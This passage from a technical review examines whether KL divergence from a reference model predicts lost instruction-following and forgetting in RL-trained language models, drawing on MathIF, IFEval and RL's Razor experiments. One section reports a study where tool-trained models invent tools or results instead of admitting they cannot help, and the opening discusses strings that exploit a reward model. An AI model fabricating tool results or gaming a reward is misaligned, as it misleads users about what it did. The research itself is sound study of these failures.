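Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, of about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token strings that the larger model overrates. A policy that used the best such string in 1% of its responses would gain less than 0.03 in reward but incur more than 13 nats of divergence. They prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true value at the optimum when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, but they doubt that this independence holds in practice.

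In RLVR the reward is usually 0 or 1, so it is bounded and cannot have heavy tails, but it can still favour responses that break an instruction.

### The shape of the decline at the optimum

Suppose a user asks for the answer alone, and the model is right more often when it shows its working. A checker that looks only at the answer then rewards breaking the instruction. How the violation rate grows as the penalty weakens depends on the best policy for each β, which is the reference model reweighted by exp(*r*/β). Dymetman proves this by rewriting the objective for any policy π as

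$$\beta\big[\log Z_\beta-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\big]$$

where π<sub>β</sub> is the reweighted reference and *Z*<sub>β</sub> is the constant that makes its probabilities sum to one. The KL term is smallest only when π equals π<sub>β</sub>, so π<sub>β</sub> is the unique best policy.

Now let *f* be any measurable behaviour on a given prompt, such as whether the response breaks the instruction. Differentiating its average under π<sub>β</sub> gives

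$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[f]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(f,r)$$

As the penalty weakens, the average of a behaviour changes smoothly, at a rate equal to the covariance between the behaviour and the reward. If the behaviour is independent of the reward under the reference model, its frequency doesn't change.

A smooth change can still be fast. Suppose the reference model commits a violation once in 1,000 responses, and the violation earns 1 extra point of reward.

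| 1/β | β | Violation rate | KL from the reference (nats per response) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no reward term | 0.1% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2% | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 13% | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 52% | 2.9 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 89% | 5.8 |

A team that lowered β from 0.20 to 0.11 would see violations go from rare to normal and might well call it a collapse. But the change is gradual when plotted against KL. In this example, each further nat adds roughly β to the violation rate, which is about 20 percentage points at β = 0.20 and about 11 at β = 0.11.

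The violation rate reaches one half when 1/β equals the logarithm of the reference model's odds against the violation, which is 6.9 here. This threshold grows only logarithmically with those odds, so a low starting rate offers little protection. At β = 0.04, a violation that the reference model commits once in a billion responses would appear in 98.6% of responses at the optimum if it earned a full extra point of reward.

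No real run would reach that point, because the model would almost never sample such a response and so could not be rewarded for it. Real runs stop well before the optimum, and they take finite, noisy steps that can become unstable. GRPO also rescales the reward and uses a penalty with a different gradient, so its β does not map directly onto the table.

The change can also look sudden because of how the policy moves during training, apart from any difference between optima. In the example above, with no penalty and a separate adjustable logit for each kind of response, gradient ascent changes the violation rate *p* at a speed proportional to *p*²(1 − *p*)². Training can reinforce a violation only after the model samples one, and each reinforcement makes another violation more likely. The rate therefore rises about 60,000 times as fast at 50% as at 0.1%. Dividing by the standard deviation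 of the rewards, as GRPO does, reduces this ratio to about 4,000. A plot of the rate against training steps would show a long flat stretch and then a jump, even without any instability.

The relation between the violation rate and KL in the table still holds along this path, so the divergence does provide a warning, reaching 0.5 nats when only 13% of responses break the instruction. But those 0.5 nats are hard to identify because the total also includes divergence from everything else the model has learned.

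*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with an unreliable checker as a differential equation for the share of wrong answers. Without a KL penalty, that share goes to 0 if the checker passes right answers more often than wrong ones, and to 1 if it passes wrong answers more often. With a penalty of any weight β above zero, the share settles at a single value in between. If β is small, that value may be so close to 1 that the penalty makes little practical difference.

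These results apply only to prompts in the training set. The objective contains no reward or penalty for other prompts, so training a policy that stored separate probabilities for each prompt would leave its responses to them unchanged. Forgetting on unrelated prompts comes from the shared weights, which the reweighting formula leaves out.

### When the network cannot represent the optimum

The smooth curve also assumes that the network can represent every reweighted policy. Dymetman shows what can go wrong when it can't, using the first section's example of five responses, three of them correct. One candidate policy is correct 93% of the time and spreads its correct answers almost as the reference does. The other is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. As β falls, the second policy eventually scores higher on the objective, because its extra accuracy outweighs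 its larger divergence penalty.

Dymetman's figures give a reverse KL of 0.44 nats for the first policy and 1.22 for the second, which puts the switch at a β of about 0.064. If a network could represent only these two policies, its best policy would jump from one to the other at that point, and the divergence would nearly triple. This example is greatly simplified, since a network has far more than two options, but it shows that the best policy can change abruptly even when the objective is smooth. KL would then jump at the same time as the behaviour, so monitoring it would give no advance warning.

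### Whether training finds the closest solution

Many policies can solve a task equally well, and how much instruction-following is lost may depend on which one training finds. Shenfeld and colleagues present a theorem that policy gradient with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the fully correct policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting point, even without a KL penalty. The theorem requires that the set of possible responses be finite and that the family of policies the model can represent be convex. Their example of such a family is an exponential family.

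The proof treats training as two alternating steps. The first samples responses from the current policy and keeps only the correct ones. Of all distributions that produce only correct responses, the resulting one is closest to the current policy in KL divergence. The second step fits the model to those responses as closely as the model family allows. Supervised fine-tuning lacks the first step because it trains on responses from another source, whose distribution can be any distance from the starting model.

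In the five-response example, the fully correct policy closest to the base model drops the two wrong answers and doubles the probability of each of the other three, at a divergence of 0.69 nats. In general, the minimum divergence needed for perfect accuracy on a prompt is log(1/*a*), where *a* is the starting accuracy. Dymetman proves that as β goes to zero, the penalised optimum approaches this closest policy. When β is exactly zero, any tendency toward one fully correct policy over another has to come from the path that training takes.

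The theorem requires every policy in the family to give every response nonzero probability, and the family to contain a policy that is never wrong. Taken literally, these conditions conflict whenever a wrong response exists, so the closest solution can only be a limit that training approaches. Shenfeld and colleagues also concede that neural networks do not in general form the kind of family the proof needs.

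The proof also assumes that each fitting step is nearly exact, with errors that add up to a finite total. Ordinary policy gradient takes one small step and then samples again, which changes the outcome even in the five-response example. If each response has its own logit, the gradient for a correct response is proportional to its current probability, so the most common correct response gains probability fastest. By the time the policy is right 99% of the time, that response's share of the correct responses has risen from 44% to 79%. The divergence is then 0.90 nats, compared with 0.64 for the closest policy with the same accuracy. In the limit, the policy gives only that response, and the divergence is 1.51 nats.

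*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of narrowing to the objective of maximising expected reward. On that account, a KL penalty counteracts the narrowing without removing its cause, and it needs careful tuning to work.

Measured divergences also look much larger than the closest solution would need. If a model starts out finding the right answer once in a million attempts, perfect accuracy requires a divergence of 13.8 nats per response. The Qwen3-4B model in the previous section, which Li and colleagues trained for correctness, diverged by roughly 313 nats. Either the closest policy that the network can represent is very far from the base model, or training did not find it. Reinforcement learning could still end closer to its starting point than supervised fine-tuning does, but that is a question for experiments.

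### Two-mode models of forgetting

Another line of theory uses a simplified model, a distribution with two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. The KL divergences in this work compare the trained policy with the target it is learning, whereas a dashboard shows the policy's divergence from the reference model. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward KL from target to policy, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse. A policy that minimises the reverse KL can settle on one peak and ignore the other, so one might expect reinforcement learning to cause more forgetting.

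In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found that whether forward or reverse KL preserves more of the old task depends on how many peaks the policy has. They trained simulated policies until their overlap with the new task's peak had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy with one peak has to leave the old task to reach the new one, and it lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. A policy with two peaks lost 0.12 under forward KL, because imitating the new data drew probability away from the old peak. Under reverse KL, the second peak moved to the new task and the old one stayed largely intact. Chen and colleagues consider the two-peak case closer to a real language model.

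Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove this formally in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*. Let *w* be the share of the model's probability on the old peak. If the peaks do not overlap, imitating only new data adds a term log(1/(1 − *w*)) to the loss. This term is smallest at *w* = 0, so the old peak disappears even if the model already represents it perfectly. Under reverse KL towards a target that keeps a share α on the old peak, the best *w* is α. The pull on the old peak's position is also weak when the peaks are far apart, because it depends on their overlap. For peaks δ standard deviations apart, the overlap is exp(−δ²/8), which is 0.61 at a distance of 2 and 0.011 at a distance of 6.

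The reassuring part of this result depends on a target that includes the old behaviour by construction. The reweighted optimum may include little of it. If the reward is one point higher at the new peak and β = 0.04, the old peak's weight relative to the new one falls by a factor of e²⁵, or about 70 billion. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan find the same danger in TTT-Discover, a recent training method that can collapse onto the higher-reward peak if its KL penalty is too weak.

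Instruction-following also fits the two-peak picture badly. Knowledge of history and skill at algebra appear in different responses, so treating them as separate peaks is reasonable. But a word limit applies to the same response that contains the algebra. If a user asks for a short derivation and the reward favours long ones, the old and new behaviours require different tokens in the same response, so the theorems' guarantee for well-separated peaks doesn't apply.

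Sampling adds a risk that does not appear in the averages. If only 1% of a policy's responses still show the old behaviour, a batch of 64 has a 53% chance of containing none, and the update is then based on the new behaviour alone. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan propose mixing in some stored examples of the old behaviour and reweighting the batch, which leaves the average gradient unchanged.

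## How much instruction-following falls in models trained to reason

Much of the evidence on lost instruction-following comes from reasoning models. In the before-and-after comparisons below, IFEval scores fall by about 2 to 23 points. The largest loss came from supervised fine-tuning. Some of the apparent loss comes from reasoning before answering, which can lower a model's score even when its weights have not changed.

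### Following instructions while solving mathematics problems

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a benchmark that adds checkable instructions to mathematics problems. Its 420 prompts range from school arithmetic to problems from AIME, a difficult American competition. The 15 types of constraint include word limits, required keywords, a ban on commas and a fixed closing sentence. Each prompt contains one, two or three constraints, in equal shares. Hard accuracy is the share of prompts in which the response meets every constraint, while soft accuracy gives partial credit for meeting some. Neither score depends on whether the mathematics is right.

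Fu and colleagues tested 23 reasoning models on MathIF. The best, Qwen3-14B, had a hard accuracy (the share of prompts on which a model meets every constraint) of 50.7%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which was trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, reached 15.5%. These scores partly reflect the difficulty of the test. Alibaba's QwQ-32B scored 40.2% on MathIF, but *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) gives its strict prompt-level accuracy on IFEval as 81.3%. Compliance also depends on the problem. Qwen3-32B met every constraint on 73% of the school arithmetic prompts and 18% of the AIME prompts.

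A low score is a loss only if the model used to score higher, so Fu and colleagues also ran IFEval on three reasoning models and on the instruction-tuned models their developers had trained them from.

| Starting model | Reasoning model | IFEval before | IFEval after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 90.4 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1-32B | 81.0 | 58.0 |
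| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | OlympicCoder-32B | 80.0 | 57.1 |

These falls of 12 to 23 points are far larger than sampling noise. But all three reasoning models were trained by supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions, so the table provides no evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning.

### Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by training four pretrained Qwen2.5 models on a dataset of about 40,000 mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning used 18,000 correct solutions written by QwQ-32B. Reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward for correct answers, and one variant added a reward of 0.1 for using the markers that separate reasoning from the answer. The table gives hard accuracy on MathIF, in percent.

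| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 16.0 | 9.3 | 9.8 |
| SFT | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| SFT, then RL | 7.9 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 8.6 |
| RL only | 9.5 | 10.5 | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| RL only, with format reward | 11.0 | 14.5 | 7.6 | 7.9 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both weaken instruction-following. The evidence is strong only for Qwen2.5-7B, which met every constraint on 67 prompts before training, 33 after supervised fine-tuning and 44 after reinforcement learning alone. The other three models started at around 40 prompts, where one standard error is about six, and fell by between two and eight after reinforcement learning alone. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning changed the count by at most three prompts in any of the four models, though by then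 the counts had little room to fall further.

The format reward kept Qwen2.5-7B at 61 prompts, close to where it started, but its average on mathematics benchmarks was 24.8% instead of 28.4%. A small format reward may therefore protect some instruction-following, although it had no such effect on the two Qwen2.5-Math models.

All four starting points were pretrained models that followed instructions poorly. In a second experiment, Fu and colleagues started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate the responses of its large reasoning model R1. They continued its training with reinforcement learning and varied the maximum response length, giving no reward to responses that exceeded it.

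| Maximum length in training | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.1 | 36.6 | 36.1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.0 | 39.9 | 28.7 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4 | 36.8 | 36.3 |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.9 | 35.9 | 40.0 |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3 | 34.1 | 39.8 |

With the longest limit, the model met every constraint on 60 prompts, down from 72. This drop is only slightly more than one standard error of the difference, but soft accuracy fell each time the limit rose. The run with the shortest limit improved compliance but made mathematics much worse. All four runs moved the model away from its starting checkpoint, yet compliance rose in one and fell in another. The length of the responses that training encourages may therefore matter as much as how far the model moves.

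### The effect of reasoning before answering

A model can follow instructions less well just because it reasons first. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran IFEval twice on each model, once normally and once with a prompt to reason step by step before answering. They report that 13 of 14 models did worse when prompted to reason, but their results table lists only 13 models, 12 of which did worse. The median change across those 13 was −5.9 points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell furthest, from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct improved by 3.4 points. These are instruction-level scores under the loose version of the test, so they can't be compared directly with Fu and colleagues' scores.

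Li, Yu and colleagues read the responses to find out why. Reasoning helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON, and with unusual word-level demands, such as using the letter *q* six times. It hurt when a model planned the content but missed a simple limit, or added a helpful remark that broke a rule, such as an English translation in a response that had to be entirely in another language. When the models reasoned first, they also attended less to the words of the constraint while writing the answer.

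Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 16 points of accuracy when prompted to reason, even though its weights were identical in both runs because no training took place between them. A model's KL divergence from itself is zero on every prompt, including one that asks it to reason, so this loss involved no divergence. Divergence from a reference model can reflect the effect only when training makes the model reason unprompted, and then mainly through changes in the reasoning trace.

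The effect is smaller in models trained to reason. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, tested five Qwen3 models with their thinking mode on and off, using the same weights and task prompts. Thinking lowered strict prompt-level accuracy on IFEval by 0.6 to 3.5 points. In four Hunyuan models from Tencent, thinking made no difference or raised accuracy by up to 3.3 points.

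Those averages combine larger gains and losses. In the Qwen3 models, 10% to 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail. Constraints that require counting or organising the whole response improved by 5.3 points, while those that require an exact form, where one stray comma means failure, got worse by 8.5. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers of similar length, the 8.5-point loss shrank to about 2 points. Much of the loss was therefore associated with changes in answer length. The Hunyuan models showed the same split between the two groups of constraints.

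A model that fails an instruction after a long reasoning trace may still be able to follow it. When Fu and colleagues repeated the constraint at the end of the trace, Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy on MathIF rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its share of correct solutions fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

A drop in score after reasoning training can combine the effect of reasoning before answering with damage to the model's ability to follow instructions. Testing the starting model with a reasoning prompt gives a rough estimate of the first effect. In tests by Li, Yu and colleagues, such a prompt lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 63.6% to 57.7%, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 30.9% without one. Reasoning first would explain only a small part of the gap between the two models. Damage from training doesn't account for all of the rest, because DeepSeek built the distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B,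 which never had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's instruction tuning.

### A small loss alongside a large change in behaviour

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, provide a cleaner test of reinforcement learning on an instruction-tuned model. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason and then call external tools, such as a search function. The model's IFEval score fell from 62.4 to 59.8, which is within sampling noise for a test of 541 prompts. Its score on ComplexBench, which tests combinations of instructions, fell from 60.8 to 59.4.

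Yin and colleagues gave a model requests that it could meet only with a particular tool, such as telling the current time in a named town, but provided no tools. The right response is to say that it can't help. Before training, the model invented a tool or a result in 34.8% of cases, and afterwards in 90.2%. When they offered an irrelevant tool instead, the rate rose from 54.7% to 100%. The model also got better at using tools that did exist, and its score on a separate tool-calling benchmark rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

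Reinforcement learning alone does not explain most of this increase. When Yin and colleagues repeated the training with the same data and rewards but without the reasoning step, the rate of invention when no tools were available rose only to 41.4%. Training the original model to reason about GSM8K problems, which involve no tools, also increased invention.

Yin and colleagues argue that these inventions are separate from a general loss of instruction-following, since IFEval scores hardly moved. This is a problem for anyone using KL divergence as a proxy for IFEval. A model that goes from often admitting it has no tool to almost never doing so has changed its output probabilities substantially on those prompts. KL divergence measured on them would reflect serious damage that IFEval misses, but a team that took the rise as a sign of lost instruction-following would misidentify the damage.

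### Instructions about the reasoning itself

Users can also give instructions about the trace, for example to reason in French or in under 80 words. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) pairs 300 questions with six types of such instructions. Across six open reasoning models, average compliance was 15.6% when the instruction applied to the trace and 57.3% when it applied to the response. No model wrote its trace in valid JSON or entirely in capitals when asked to.

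This gap is between the reasoning trace and the final answer, and there is no evidence that training caused a loss. Kwon and colleagues did not test the models from before reinforcement learning, many of which would not have written a separate trace. Rewards that check only the final answer do not reward following instructions in the trace.

Some direct training improves instruction-following. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on 238 examples with compliant traces. Compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%. With a further 715 examples, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%. The fine-tuning must have moved the model away from its starting checkpoint, so here a larger divergence would have accompanied better instruction-following and less accurate answers.

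### Recent training that keeps or improves the ability

Newer results show that a loss can be avoided. *SEIF* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewards instruction-following itself. Its 7-billion-parameter model started at 73.9 on IFEval and reached between 75.8 and 78.6, depending on the training schedule. It also improved on five other benchmarks, including one for writing, so the gain probably didn't come only from learning IFEval's constraints.

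Training on an unrelated task can also leave instruction-following largely intact. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) reports IFEval scores for one model before and after training it separately on three tasks. The model scored 82.5% before training and 83.8%, 83.3% and 80.5% after. The training method is a form of self-distillation, so the results are not direct evidence about GRPO.

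In all these results, instruction-following falls much less after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning on another model's traces. A useful warning signal for reinforcement learning would have to detect a fall of two or three points on IFEval, which is hard to distinguish from noise even when a team measures it directly.

### KL divergence in released reasoning models

Kini and colleagues compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones on toxicity, stereotyping, ethical judgement, privacy, refusal of harmful requests, and questions about recent news. They also measured KL divergence, but only in models of 1.5 billion parameters. They estimated reverse KL in nats per response by averaging the plain log-ratio over sampled responses.

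| Model | Reference | News questions | Ethics | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-1.5B (pretrained) | 13 | 9 | 23 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B (RL) | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 8 | 19 | 346 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 12 | 27 | 357 |
| s1.1-1.5B (SFT) | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 294 | 410 | 474 |

The ethics and toxicity columns show results for neutral system prompts. Kini and colleagues observe that the models with the largest KL values tend to regress the most, and they suggest that developers report KL on sensitive prompts as a warning signal. They describe the analysis as diagnostic and do not claim that divergence causes the harm.

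Among the 1.5-billion-parameter models in the table, DeepScaleR and the distilled model have almost the same KL on toxicity prompts and similar toxicity scores, 23.6% and 23.3%. The model with the largest KL, s1.1, has the highest score, 40.4%, compared with 11.9% for the instruction-tuned reference. The paper's headline averages seem to contradict this pattern, since toxicity averages 31% for the reinforcement-learning models and 20% for the distilled ones. But those averages include models of different sizes. The 31% also covers two Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters, and the 20% also covers distilled models with 7 to 14 billion.

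That pattern rests on three reasoning models, two of which are closely related. DeepScaleR was trained with reinforcement learning starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the distilled model in the row below it, rather than from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The 346 nats therefore combine the effects of distillation and reinforcement learning, and most of the divergence was probably there before reinforcement learning began. Subtracting one row from the other would not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because KL divergences do not add up across training stages.

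Kini and colleagues attribute the higher toxicity to GRPO-style training, partly because DeepCoder, trained by reinforcement learning on programming, scores 23.9%, nearly the same as DeepScaleR. But the distilled model has that score too, without any reinforcement learning. For the DeepScaleR pair, the better explanation is that the toxicity came from the distilled starting point and reinforcement learning hardly changed it.

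The distilled model also didn't start from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. DeepSeek made it from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so its 357 nats include the differences between two separately trained Qwen models. Of the three reasoning models in the table, only s1.1 could have been trained directly from the reference model.

Fu and colleagues tested both DeepScaleR and its true starting point, a distilled model, on MathIF, which measures instruction-following. Hard accuracy was 17.1% for the distilled model and 14.5% for DeepScaleR, a fall of 11 prompts out of 420. Their own run with the 8,000-token limit had a similar fall of 12 prompts. The right KL divergence to compare with DeepScaleR's fall would be the one between DeepScaleR and the distilled model, but the audit measured both against a third model.

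### An indirect test of instruction-following

The audit includes no instruction-following benchmark, but its news questions test something similar, because the prompt asks for the exact answer and no other information. Kini and colleagues count exact matches separately from responses that contain the right answer among other text. On questions from 2023, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave an exact match 2.7% of the time and the right answer with extra text 6.4% of the time. All three 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models still gave the right answer with extra text in 4.9% to 9.7% of cases, but they scored zero on exact matches.

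This happened at a KL of 8 nats in DeepScaleR and 294 in s1.1. The score was already near zero in the reference model, so it cannot be used to tell whether the larger divergence did more harm. The DeepScaleR result does suggest that a complete loss of this behaviour can accompany a divergence of 8 nats. Instruction tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B produced a larger divergence, 13 nats, on the same kind of prompt, so a threshold based on KL alone would have flagged the instruction tuning first.

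Training a model to reason does not always reduce instruction-following. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 gave exact matches on 14.8% of the 2023 questions, compared with 4.3% for its instruction-tuned counterpart. Larger models can also improve on other measures. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a toxicity score of 15.7%, less than half that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

KL values from different columns of the audit are not comparable because divergence per response grows with length. DeepScaleR's divergence is about 40 times as large on toxicity prompts as on news questions, but the toxicity prompts call for about 150 words and the news questions call for a bare answer. Kini and colleagues do not report response lengths or separate the trace from the answer, so longer traces could also explain some of the difference between s1.1 and the other models.

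### The limits of comparing finished models

A released model has usually gone through several rounds of training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, then more supervised fine-tuning, and finally reinforcement learning for reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness. A single score for the final model cannot show which rounds improved instruction-following and which reduced it.

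It can even be unclear which model a reasoning model was trained from. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains that R1's second round of supervised fine-tuning started again from the pretrained V3 model, so R1 was not trained from the instruction-tuned V3. Li, Yu and colleagues report IFEval scores of 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3 and 83.3% for R1, but this gap can't be read as a loss from reasoning training, and a KL divergence between the two would not measure how far any training run moved the model. *INFUSER* (2026) points out that the training history of Qwen3's instruction-tuned checkpoints is private, which makes later gains and regressions much harder to attribute.

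Developers are also unlikely to release a checkpoint that has started to produce nonsense, so released models under-represent the failures that a KL alarm is supposed to catch. Even a perfect before-and-after pair gives only one divergence and one change in score. A model that lost 3 points steadily over 1,000 steps would look the same as one that lost all 3 in the last 20 steps, unless there were also IFEval scores from checkpoints saved during the run.

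## The experiments that found divergence predicts forgetting

Testing whether divergence and forgetting rise together takes many training runs from the same starting model. In *RL's Razor*, released in September 2025 and published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models. They concluded that the KL divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets, whichever training method produced it. Much of the later work on forgetting responds to this paper. Its evidence comes from a 3-billion-parameter language model and a tiny image classifier, and its best-known number comes from the classifier.

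### Language models on three tasks

The language-model runs all started from the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Shenfeld and colleagues trained it on one task at a time: mathematics problems, undergraduate-level chemistry questions, or requests that require the right command to a software tool. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with 64 responses per prompt, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty.

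Supervised fine-tuning used the same prompts, each paired with a correct response to imitate. For mathematics, Shenfeld and colleagues sampled up to 16 responses per problem from DeepSeek-R1 and kept one that reached the known answer, finding one for 96% of the problems. For chemistry, they did the same with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Shenfeld and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size, schedule and number of passes over the data, because a high learning rate can increase forgetting with either method and a single run of each would have been a poor comparison. The values they list give 80 combinations for supervised fine-tuning and 10 for reinforcement learning on each task. They compared the methods along the Pareto frontier, the set of runs that no other run beats on both new-task accuracy and retention of old abilities.

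Retention meant performance on six benchmarks unrelated to the training task. HellaSwag and WinoGrande test common sense, MMLU tests academic knowledge, TruthfulQA tests resistance to popular misconceptions, HumanEval tests programming, and IFEval tests instruction-following.

Under reinforcement learning, accuracy on the new task rose while performance on the old benchmarks barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only by losing old abilities. In mathematics, even a small gain came with a sharp loss. In chemistry and tool use, the loss was modest at first, then grew quickly as new-task accuracy rose. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the supervised chemistry runs on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and found the same trade-off from a higher starting point. They also found the gap between the two methods in a robot-control model that was trained to pick up a can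 and then tested on opening and closing drawers.

In the language models, a quadratic function of forward KL on the new task explained 71% of the variance in forgetting.

The relationship is real but leaves a lot of scatter. With 29% of the variance unexplained, the curve's typical error is 54% of the original spread. If forgetting varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, predictions from KL would typically miss by 2.7 points, which is about as large as the IFEval losses after reinforcement learning in the previous section. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, and point out that the errors average zero. But this does not show that noise is the cause, because the errors of any least-squares curve with a constant term average zero.

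### A network small enough for hundreds of runs

Finding the best predictor of forgetting requires many training runs, and reinforcement learning on a language model takes too much compute to run to convergence that many times. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore built a small version of the problem from two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing).

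In the ParityMNIST task, the network receives an image of a digit and has to output any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. As in language tasks, very different distributions over outputs can all be fully correct.

The network had three layers, ten outputs and an extra input indicating the task. Shenfeld and colleagues pretrained it on 500 images from each collection, then fine-tuned it on parity alone and measured how much worse it got at classifying clothing. Reinforcement learning rewarded any label of the right parity. Supervised fine-tuning needed specific labels, so they made up two labelling schemes. The first labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. The second labelled each even digit 0 or 4 at random, and each odd digit 1 or 5.

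Suppose the pretrained network gives 18% probability to each of the five right labels for an image and 2% to each of the five wrong ones. Fine-tuned networks that are right every time can still differ in their reverse KL from the pretrained network. It is 0.11 nats for a network that spreads its probability evenly over the five right labels, 1.02 nats for one that splits it evenly between labels 0 and 4, and 1.71 nats for one that always outputs 0.

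Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network with each method, using 15 learning rates, two schedules, and one or two passes over the data. They saved checkpoints during training, which gave them about 500 points per method. The small network reproduced the gap between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. When they plotted forgetting against forward KL, the points for both kinds of training fell along a single curve, and a quadratic fit explained 96% of the variance.

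The two labelling schemes make this more convincing than the number alone. They gave different trade-offs between parity accuracy and forgetting, yet their points fell on the same curve when forgetting was plotted against KL. The algorithm stayed fixed and only the arbitrary choice of labels changed, so a difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning cannot explain the match.

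Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the direction of each weight update in this network with the direction that increases the loss on the clothing task. Updates that caused a larger change in KL on the parity task tended to align more closely with that direction. In the small network, KL and forgetting are therefore also linked within a run.

### Rival predictors

The same network let Shenfeld and colleagues test other quantities that might predict forgetting. They fitted a quadratic to each one.

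| Quantity | *R*² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Squared-difference (L2) distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weight change, total absolute size | 0.34 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Change in activations, L1 | 0.52 |
| Change in activations, L2 | 0.55 |

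Change in the weights predicted forgetting poorly, because large changes could cause no forgetting and small ones could cause some. The curve relating forgetting to change in the activations, the network's internal signals, was different for each training method.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning appeared to alter only a few weights because the models were trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format too coarse to register very small updates. When they trained with 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse. This counts against some researchers' suggestion that reinforcement learning forgets less because it alters so few weights.

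The paper concludes that no other measure comes close to forward KL, which slightly overstates its advantage, since reverse KL reached 0.93. That result is encouraging for teams monitoring a training run, because most dashboards already show reverse KL. But it comes from a network with ten possible outputs, where software can compute both directions exactly. For the language models, the paper reports a fit only for forward KL, and the values are estimates subject to sampling problems.

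The comparison omits an obvious alternative, KL divergence on the old task. A large language model has too many earlier tasks to measure, but this network has only one, with a test set of clothing pictures, so the measurement was possible. The results show that divergence on the new task predicts forgetting well in this network, but not that it does so as well as divergence on the old task would.

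### Separating KL from the training algorithm

KL could correlate with forgetting without affecting it, because reinforcement learning might protect old abilities in some other way and also happen to produce a small KL. Shenfeld and colleagues ran two experiments on the small network to check this.

In one experiment, supervised fine-tuning used "oracle" labels. For each image, these were sampled from the distribution closest to the pretrained network's among those that always give a correct label. This distribution sets the probability of every wrong label to zero and scales up the others to sum to one. (The paper's formula minimises forward KL, which is infinite for any distribution that excludes the wrong labels, but minimising reverse KL gives the same result.) Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so imitating fixed labels does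 not in itself cause the extra forgetting.

The test is less demanding than it sounds. The parity labels in pretraining were random digits of the right parity, and a network that had learned this would produce similar oracle labels. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels is then close to continued pretraining, so the network should change little in any respect, including its KL divergence from the base model.

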